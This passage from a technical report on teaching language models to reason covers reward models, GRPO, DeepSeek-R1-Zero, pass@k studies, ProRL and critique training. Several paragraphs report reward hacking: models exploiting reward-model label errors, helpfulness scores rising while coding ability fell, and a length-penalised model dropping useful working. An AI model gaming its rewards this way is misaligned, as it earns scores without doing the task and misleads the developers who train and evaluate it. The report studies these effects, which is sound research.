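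More surprisingly, the outcome reward model did about as well as the process reward model. It agreed with people's step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer to check it. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where flawed reasoning is less likely to lead to a wrong answer. The process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model before training on the step labels, so the two models weren't independent.

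None of this feedback gave an advantage on less familiar problems. On pre-algebra questions from another dataset, all the models got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of training.

### Step scores in RL

GRPO can use step scores too. In Shao and colleagues' version, a process reward model scores each step, and the program normalizes the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If an attempt's three steps have normalized scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, their tokens get advantages of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. Training therefore penalizes the sound first step as well, though less than the faulty last one.

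In the test with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, step scores produced better results than whole-answer scores on two benchmarks. Both kinds of score came from reward models, so the test doesn't show that step scores are better than a verifier's. Because the step scores are added together, a model could in principle raise its advantages by padding an attempt with easy steps that each score above average.

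Step labels are also unreliable. Shao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, although trained annotators wrote them carefully. PRM800K comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), another early study of step-by-step feedback. RL reinforces whatever scores well, so a model may find and repeat the errors that a reward model learned from its labels. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure.

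In 2025, Guo and colleagues rejected both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed reward hacking in large-scale RL, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computing and complicated training. They did use reward models for open-ended requests, where no verifier exists. In one case, performance on programming contests fell while scores from a model that judged helpfulness kept rising. They therefore used reward-model scores for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage.

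Models can also exploit simple scoring formulas. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a score that combined correctness with a term for length, meant to discourage needlessly long working. The score rose steadily while the answers got shorter. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model reached 63.4% accuracy with an average of 291 tokens, compared with 78.2% and 536 tokens for GRPO with correctness alone. Wang and colleagues describe the result as rote memorization of final answers. That seems too strong, since the model still solved most of the problems, but its answers clearly omitted useful working.

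To fix this, they gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct, and replaced the length formula with a reward model that judged conciseness. With both changes, they report 8.1% higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO and 19.9% shorter answers.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RL without prior worked solutions is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without SFT. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers, but didn't tell it how to reason. A verifier scored the final answer, and a second rule rewarded use of the markers.

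Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The most common answer among several attempts was correct on 86.7% of the problems.

Unlike the smaller Llama model that failed at Chu and colleagues' card game without prior SFT, DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some hard problems, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. Lambert notes that RL for reasoning seems to have become practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before this training can work.

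DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot model, shares the same base but had conventional SFT and RL, so it gives a rough comparison:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
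| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

The CNMO result is good evidence of transfer, since the contest took place after the base model's training data ended and the RL questions came from competitions before 2023. The gains are also unaided. But the two models' training wasn't matched, and the scores don't measure whether the working was sound. R1-Zero's working was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, but neither problem affected its score. Its instruction-following score fell below the base model's 58.6%.

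To make the reasoning more readable, Guo and colleagues collected correct attempts by R1-Zero, had people and language models rewrite them, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of the rewritten attempts. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0% on AIME. Further RL raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8% after two more stages. Imitating a few thousand examples thus recovered much of what R1-Zero had learned from millions of scored attempts, but only because those attempts had supplied the examples.

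### Did self-checking emerge?

Guo and colleagues claim that R1-Zero developed reflection and self-checking by itself, because nobody had shown it how to reason. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training. Its combined use of ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more common after step 8,000. The paper calls this an "aha moment", after a phrase in one of the model's attempts.

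The word counts are weak evidence for the claim. Longer answers can contain more of all ten words, which include "but" and "however". The use of "wait" also rose suddenly at about the time the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, at step 8,200. They attribute the jumps in length and accuracy at that point to the new limit, which may also have contributed to the rise in "wait".

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data included many examples of written reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. RL may have made this kind of reasoning more frequent instead of creating it, which leaves open whether scoring can produce new abilities at all.

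It's also unclear how much of the apparent checking helped the model solve problems. In the attempt that gave the "aha moment" its name, the model squares both sides of an equation, isolates the remaining root and squares again. Then it writes "Wait, wait", and in the published excerpt it goes back to the original equation and starts the same algebra again.

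## Does scoring create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Pass@1 can't distinguish between these explanations, but pass@k with a large k partly can. If the base model solves the same problems when given a few hundred attempts at each, then RL has mostly made existing successes more frequent.

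Shao and colleagues noticed signs of this while developing GRPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues then tested it systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025).

### Base models catch up

They compared models before and after RL in three fields:

| Field | Models before RL | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024 |
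| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on the smallest and hardest ones, including AIME. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened even to two RL-trained models known for their AIME results, which started nearly 30% ahead on that test. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook RL-trained models in programming and in mathematics with images.

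In a made-up example, model A always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Model B has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. If one success is enough to count a problem as solved, B scores 5% with one attempt and 99.4% with 100, overtaking A at the 14th. B can therefore solve twice as many problems as A, given enough attempts. RL could turn a model like B into one like A by strengthening whichever method succeeds most often. The model would then reliably solve problems that suit that method but stop solving those that need a rarely used alternative.

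In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on 821 other problems from the collection and on MATH-500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
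| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on Omni-MATH but barely changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four.

The paper's summary, that base models consistently score higher at large k, slightly overstates these results. After 150 steps, the GRPO model was still one point ahead of its base on MATH-500 at k = 256. Models trained with the five other RL algorithms tested also kept a small lead there, and three of the five were very slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. Moderate RL seems to leave the set of solvable problems roughly unchanged, and the clear losses come with longer training.

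The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including only one it hadn't solved before.

RL also makes a model's attempts more alike, which would by itself lower its score when it gets many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues therefore sampled the RL-trained model more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its score rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

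By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to copy solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that copying can add new reasoning patterns, while current RL methods only select among existing ones. But here too the teacher had been trained with large-scale RL, so the comparison doesn't show how it acquired those patterns.

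### Right answers from wrong working

A model that gets a thousand attempts at a problem can also find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would hit the right answer to about 64% of them.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might come from unsound reasoning, so they read the working for problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six problems and the RL-trained model for four of six.

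Judging a model's working by eye is difficult, though. The paper prints one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem gives the numbers of residents who own various items and asks how many own all four. The final part of the solution uses a sound method, but the model reaches the correct answer, 73, by luck, because two addition errors cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905, then subtracts this total from the first.

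Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers account for much of the base models' recovery. Their alternative measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If $d$ of $n$ attempts meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

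This is the usual pass@k estimate with $d$ in place of the number of correct answers. If a model gets 10 of 1,000 attempts right, but only one of the 10 has sound working, its pass@100 is about 65% and its CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

Wen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of solutions to check, too many to read by hand, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It checked each solution three times, and they report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested.

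The base model caught up again under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorized solutions could not have helped. The difference was slight on MATH-500 and a set of easier competition problems, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the RL training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

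The judge removed, for example, one of the base model's solutions to an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The solution treated the rhombus as a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

The evidence that the judge is reliable comes from hand-checked cases, but most of these were difficult, so they can't be used to estimate its overall error rate. Even a low error rate matters at large k. Suppose the judge passes 5% of unsound solutions, and a model produces 50 solutions to a problem that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. The chance that the judge passes at least one is 92%. Requiring it to pass the same solution three times cuts this to under 1% if its errors are independent, but doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

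Errors of this kind would make the base model look better than it is, so they can't explain the gap, but wrongly rejecting the base model's solutions could. The judge's instructions list missing steps as a fault, and the base model writes much shorter answers. A later study measured an average of 1,426 tokens per answer for the base model and 4,989 for the RL-trained model. Some of the base model's solutions may therefore have failed because they were terse.

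Wen and colleagues also explain why scoring only final answers should favour sound working. Let $q$ be the share of attempts with sound working, $\alpha$ the chance that sound working gives a correct answer, $\beta$ the same chance for unsound working, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

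With $q = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36. Training therefore makes sound working more common whenever it succeeds more often than unsound working, even though the verifier doesn't check the working itself. But if $q$ is 0, GRPO has no sound working to reinforce. The argument supports the claim that RL improves the quality of reasoning, and is equally compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that RL selects from what the base model can already do.

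When Wen and colleagues repeated the RL training, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the start. But after 180 training steps, when the model solved the easier training problems on almost every attempt, a substantial fraction of its correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

CoT-Pass@K weakens the evidence from AIME, where guessing is easy. The curves also crossed on the programming problems, and CoT-Pass@K weakens that evidence much less, because a wrong program seldom passes a whole set of tests by luck.

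### Problems gained and lost

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could produce a solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. Saying that a model "can't" solve a problem therefore has to mean that its chance of success is below some threshold, and testing for a lower threshold takes more attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate of up to 1.2% remains plausible after 256 failures in a row, and up to about 0.04% after 8,192.

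Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, used these larger numbers. For mathematics they gave most models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem, and for other subjects 1,024 or 2,048. They then sorted the problems by which model of each pair had solved them at least once:

| RL-trained model | Both solved | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
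| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, and also did for a 1B language model and a 7B model that reads images. Some of these changes must be noise, since a problem with a very low success rate can count as solved in one set of attempts and unsolved in the next. Chance could easily explain a difference such as 23 against 16, but not 175 against 48. Many of the "base" models had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they could solve most of the problems before RL began, which left little room for gains.

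The "leash" of the title is this tendency to stay within what the starting model can already do. Wu and colleagues compared scoring with copying by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either DAPO, a variant of GRPO, or SFT. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). The starting model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts. Across six tests, SFT never reduced the number of problems solved with 256 attempts, whereas DAPO reduced it on four and raised it on two.

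Longer training made the results worse in this study as well. After 30 steps of DAPO, a 1.5B model could solve 13 olympiad problems that it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve 22 others. After 300 steps, it had gained five and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the number of solvable problems rose at first, then fell below its starting level.

### Prolonged training

Researchers at Nvidia had reported a more hopeful result in 2025, that their method ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They suspected that earlier studies had trained models in a single field and stopped before real exploration began. ProRL runs GRPO for much longer, starting from a 1.5B-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep the attempts varied, it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, and it replaces that copy from time to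 time so the model can keep moving away from its starting point.

The two ProRL models in the table therefore test that claim. The test was probably fairly sympathetic to ProRL, since four of the eight people who wrote *The Invisible Leash?* had also worked on it. Overall, training did not expand the range of problems the models could solve. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3%.

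But the results varied greatly among tasks in Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that ProRL had used in training:

- On hard graph colouring, where connected points need different colours, ProRL got 96% of first attempts right and the starting model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%.
- On a task about counting legs, ProRL went from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024. The starting model went from 4% to 40%.
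- On three tasks, including graph colouring with 20 points and transforming a row of digits, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that the researchers tried.

Only the last group suggests that training extended what the model can do. Even there, a model can score higher just by learning the answer format the verifier accepts. The starting model often wrote a valid answer in the wrong format, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before counting successes, which the original ProRL evaluation had not done. The trained model still led on the three tasks after these changes, although some formatting problems may remain.

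ProRL-1.5B-v2 also solved 48 problems outside Reasoning Gym that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. So RL with scores alone can enable a model to solve new problems. But these were relatively few, and for each one gained, the model no longer solved more than three others that its starting model had solved.

### Combining skills that already exist

Wu and colleagues suggest that all three tasks require many small operations, and that the starting model may perform each one fairly well but rarely get them all right in the same attempt. Rewarding the few complete successes would then make the model more reliable at combining them.

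They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has to colour a graph with 20 points and gets each point right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a complete solution is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, and the chance of getting at least one complete solution in 8,192 attempts is still less than 1%. If training raises the success rate for each point to 90%, the chance of a complete solution on a single attempt rises to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, even though the model has learned no new operation.

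RL couldn't produce this improvement by training on the 20-point problem, because every attempt in nearly every group would fail, leaving nothing to reinforce. Training on smaller graphs could produce it. With five points, the same model succeeds on about 3% of attempts, so roughly 40% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. The improved handling of single points could then carry over to larger graphs.

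A proper test would be to train models only on short combinations and then measure pass@k on longer ones. Nadgir and colleagues' experiments with artificial sequences come closest so far, but their models learned by copying. The results therefore show that composition is possible, but not that training with scores can produce it.

### A few solutions at the edge

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains at high k. Their method deals directly with groups in which every attempt fails. It has three stages, which they repeat three times:

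1. The model makes 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 mathematics problems, in three separate runs. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at the edge of the model's ability. Some took the model more than 32 attempts, and others it never solved. The model trains on these solutions with SFT.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough that it sometimes solves.

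The researchers applied the method to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. These are the AIME 2024 results at k = 256:

| Model | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
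| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

The most striking case is Llama on MATH-500, where pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary RL but rose to 88.0% with the curriculum. The curriculum used only 60 teacher solutions for this model over the three rounds.

These gains don't come from scores alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. The result therefore agrees with Yue and colleagues' view that new patterns have to come from outside the model. It also suggests that very few solutions can be enough if they concern the right problems. (Hints, which the report covers later, also aim to produce a first success.) But Cai and colleagues compared only the starting models, ordinary RL and the full method. They didn't test the teacher's solutions without RL,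 or the three rounds of RL without the teacher, so their comparison can't show which part produced the gains.

The low starting scores are a bigger concern. Wen and colleagues trusted DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to judge a 32B model's working, yet here it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an older 1.5B DeepSeek model solved 83.3% within 256 attempts. The test conditions, perhaps the prompt or the permitted length, probably made the models score below their ability. If so, part of the gain may come from adapting to those conditions.

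Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table gives the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH-500, and another gives it 46.1%. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally left 86 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, but its percentages imply 53. The pass@256 percentages are consistent with each other, though, and they rose or held steady for all five models on all three tests. These results justify repeating the experiment with the missing comparisons and a better test setup.

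The other studies are also limited, because their largest models had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's size, and most of their RL runs were short by the standards of leading developers. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

### Does a dependable success count as learning to reason?

Suppose RL only raised a model's chance of solving a certain kind of problem from 2% to 90%. One could argue that the model has learned no new reasoning, because it could already produce every step of the solution. The distinction between new abilities and greater reliability matters in practice when someone can easily check answers. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs might run 10,000 attempts at an open problem and need only one to succeed. A model that has become more reliable on familiar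 problems but lost its rare successes elsewhere would be worse for that purpose.

However, pass@k gives the model credit for picking out the correct attempt, which the verifier does. The model's own probabilities can be a poor guide to which of 50 attempts is right, as they were for Codex-S. A pupil who hands in 50 different solutions to an equation, one of them correct, and can't say which, hasn't solved it. If she later gets 45 out of 50 equations right at the first try, her teacher would say she has learned to solve equations, even though she had occasionally produced a correct solution before.

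Much of reasoning also involves choosing which step to take. If reasoning is a search, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, then a model that gets better at choosing among steps it already knew gets better at reasoning, provided that the improvement carries over to new problems and the steps are sound. The four criteria from the start of the report don't require that the model had no chance of success before training.

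Learning to solve problems dependably can count as learning to reason, even if the model gains no new ability. There is reasonable evidence that scoring teaches models to reason in this sense, including gains on AIME 2025 when the working has to be sound. There is much less evidence that it creates new abilities. When scores are the only feedback, the clearest cases are ProRL's three puzzle tasks and a few dozen other problems.

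## Does learning to write critiques make a model a better solver?

Besides copying solutions and having its own attempts scored, a model can learn to write critiques, which say what is wrong with an attempt. The test is whether this helps the model later, when it is given only a problem and no attempt to critique.

Learning to write critiques could plausibly make a model a better solver. Suppose a model has to explain what is wrong with rewriting $3(x + 4) - 5 = 22$ as $3x + 4 - 5 = 22$ and concluding that $x = 23/3$. The explanation depends on the rule that the 3 multiplies the whole bracket, and applying that rule would also prevent the mistake. But a model might instead learn that answers with fractions are usually wrong, which would improve its marking without improving its algebra.

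### Copying critiques instead of solutions

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, tried the simplest method. They kept the ordinary SFT loss but put both the problem $x$ and somebody's answer $y$ in the prompt, and made a critique $c$ the text to copy:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

The loss covers only the critique, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the critiques. In one example, an answer about cell division says that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. The critique corrects this to meiosis, approves the rest, and ends with the verdict "wrong". At test time, the model solves problems directly, without writing a critique.

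The training set had 50,000 questions from educational and quiz websites, about two-thirds of them mathematical. The answers were unreliable, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of them correct, so more than half of the critiques approve an answer. The researchers compared this training with three kinds of SFT. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Texts to copy | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
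|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best kind of SFT by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved outside mathematics, with its score on graduate-level science questions rising from 31.0% to 39.4%.

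The paper also compares the method with SimpleRL, an open replication of DeepSeek-R1's training. On five mathematics tests, critique training averaged 50.2%, while SimpleRL averaged 48.9% with RL alone and 50.9% when SFT came first. Critique training took 8 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and SimpleRL took 1,152. But the 8 hours exclude the computing GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. RL alone had no stronger model to learn from, so the comparison mainly shows that learning from one takes less training compute than finding solutions by trial.

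### What explains the gain?

The result shows that critiques can be better texts to imitate than solutions, and there are several possible reasons for this. It doesn't show that critical thinking beats imitation, because critique fine-tuning is still imitation.

The teacher's strength explains only part of the gain, since training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions helped less. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.0%, five points below its result with GPT-4o's critiques but still slightly above its result with GPT-4o's answers. The length of the critiques doesn't explain much either, since the model still reached 55.2% with critiques about as long as the SFT texts.

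The source of the questions and answers made a large difference to SFT and a small one to critique training:

| Source | SFT on its answers | Training on critiques of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct (the websites) | 35.1% | 57.1% |
| MetaMathQA | 37.5% | 53.3% |
| NuminaMath | 47.3% | 53.2% |

The advantage of critiques shrinks from 22 points to about 6 as the answers to imitate improve. Critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own attempts worked nearly as well as critiques of the website answers (55.1%).

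Part of the advantage may also come from SFT making the model worse. Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.4% of a set of grade-school problems before training, 77.4% after training on GPT-4o's answers and 88.8% after training on its critiques. Training on solutions may replace a way of writing solutions that already worked, while training on critiques mostly leaves it unchanged. This is a conjecture, but it fits with another result, in which adding 50,000 high-quality worked solutions to the critiques lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 57.1% to 54.8%.

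A useful control, missing from the paper's ablations, would be to train on the same critiques with the answer deleted from the prompt. If the model improved just as much, judging the answer would explain little of the gain.

Some evidence suggests that the models did not become good judges. When Wang, Yue and Chen had the trained model check its own solutions and retry if it found an error, its accuracy on the MATH test fell by about one to two points. It approved the claim that four bowls and four glasses can form only one pairing, and on another occasion it rejected the correct answer, 16.

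GPT-4o's critiques were not always sound either. The researchers inspected 50 and found faults in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o approves a wrong solution to a quadratic equation, and the correction printed in the paper is also wrong. (The roots should be $(-25 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$. The original solution has $-5$ in place of $-25$, and the correction repairs that but replaces $\sqrt{4191}$ with $5\sqrt{213}$.)

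### Self-written critiques and a stronger model's

If critiques help because of what a stronger model puts in them, a model shouldn't gain much from its own. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, using models that already wrote long chains of thought. Each model solved a problem and then critiqued its solution at length. The researchers kept only the critiques that ended with the correct answer and trained the model on them.

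They also had DeepSeek-R1 write critiques and solutions for comparison. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024:

| Texts to copy | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o's short critiques from *Critique Fine-Tuning* | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Its own solutions | 57.9% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 59.2% | 86.7% |
| Its own critiques | 60.2% | 86.7% |
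| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 90.0% |

The model's own critiques raised pass@1 as much as the stronger model's did. The difference in pass@16 is one problem out of 30. The short critiques that had helped other models made this one much worse, probably because they taught it to write less. So whether critiques help depends on how well they suit the model.

Training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques did seem to produce a better critic. The researchers asked the models to correct answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 23.3% of which were already correct. After the untrained model's corrections, only 20.0% were correct, compared with 33.3% for the model trained on its own critiques and 40.0% for the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's. All three did far worse than when they solved the problems without seeing another model's answer, so reading a wrong answer seems to have made them less accurate, and training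 on critiques reduced this effect without removing it.

Averaged over four tests, the 7B model scored 58.5% before training, 59.1% after copying its own solutions and 61.7% after copying its own critiques. The last figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of seven mixtures of critiques that corrected an answer and critiques that confirmed one, all compared on the same four tests. The other six mixtures scored between 60.2% and 60.8%, so the real advantage over copying solutions is probably between one and two points. A 1.5B model gained only half a point.

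A critique that has to end with the correct answer often contains a second solution, written after reading the first. Such critiques resemble the search records in Ren and colleagues' experiments, which also contain mistakes followed by recoveries. The benefit may come more from these recoveries than from anything specific to critiques.

### Scoring the verdict

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write critiques without giving it any to copy. The model reads a programming problem and a candidate program, reasons about the program, and gives a verdict. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. A program counts as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests. This standard is lenient because slow tests sometimes fail correct programs.

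This training has no stronger teacher. The candidate programs came from a model that solved 32.2% of the problems, while Qwen3-4B, one of the models in training, solved 43.7%. The researchers turned a fifth of an ordinary RL dataset into judging tasks and left the rest as problems to solve. They also tried other proportions with Qwen3-4B:

| Share of judging tasks | LiveCodeBench v5 | BigCodeBench, hard problems | Average of five coding scores |
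|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2% | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| 0% (ordinary RL) | 56.6% | 23.0% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 23.0% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 46.2% |
| 100% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 44.5% |

The 20% mixture beat ordinary RL by 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench. It also did better on four kinds of logic task, including puzzles about who lives in which house. The average score across the four was 46.7% before training, 48.8% after ordinary RL and 52.8% after training with the mixture. The gains on logic tasks are good evidence of transfer, because all the training problems concerned programming.

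The last row isolates the effect of training a model to judge. A model that received no reward for writing programs did as well on LiveCodeBench as one trained only to write them. But on average it did worse than the model trained with ordinary RL, and slightly worse than before training. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training had skewed it too far toward judging solutions instead of producing them.

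The LiveCodeBench results deserve some caution because the researchers used that benchmark to choose the best checkpoint. On the other four scores, the model trained on the mixture beat ordinary RL by an average of 1.2 points. It also wrote longer chains of thought. When the researchers had it think even longer, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 59.0% to 62.0%, so extra length could account for much of a 2.4-point lead.

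As with critique fine-tuning, the model became better at solving problems but still couldn't reliably check its own work. The researchers had it write ten programs per problem and 64 critiques of each, but submitting the program with the most approvals didn't improve its score. They suggest that the training helps while the model is still reasoning, before it has a finished program to judge.

### Scoring what the critique achieves

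A right verdict can come with a useless explanation. The alternative is to show the critique to a solver and score the revised answer. If $R(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $v(c)$ is the verdict in the critique (also 1 or 0), and $y'$ is the revision, the two rewards are

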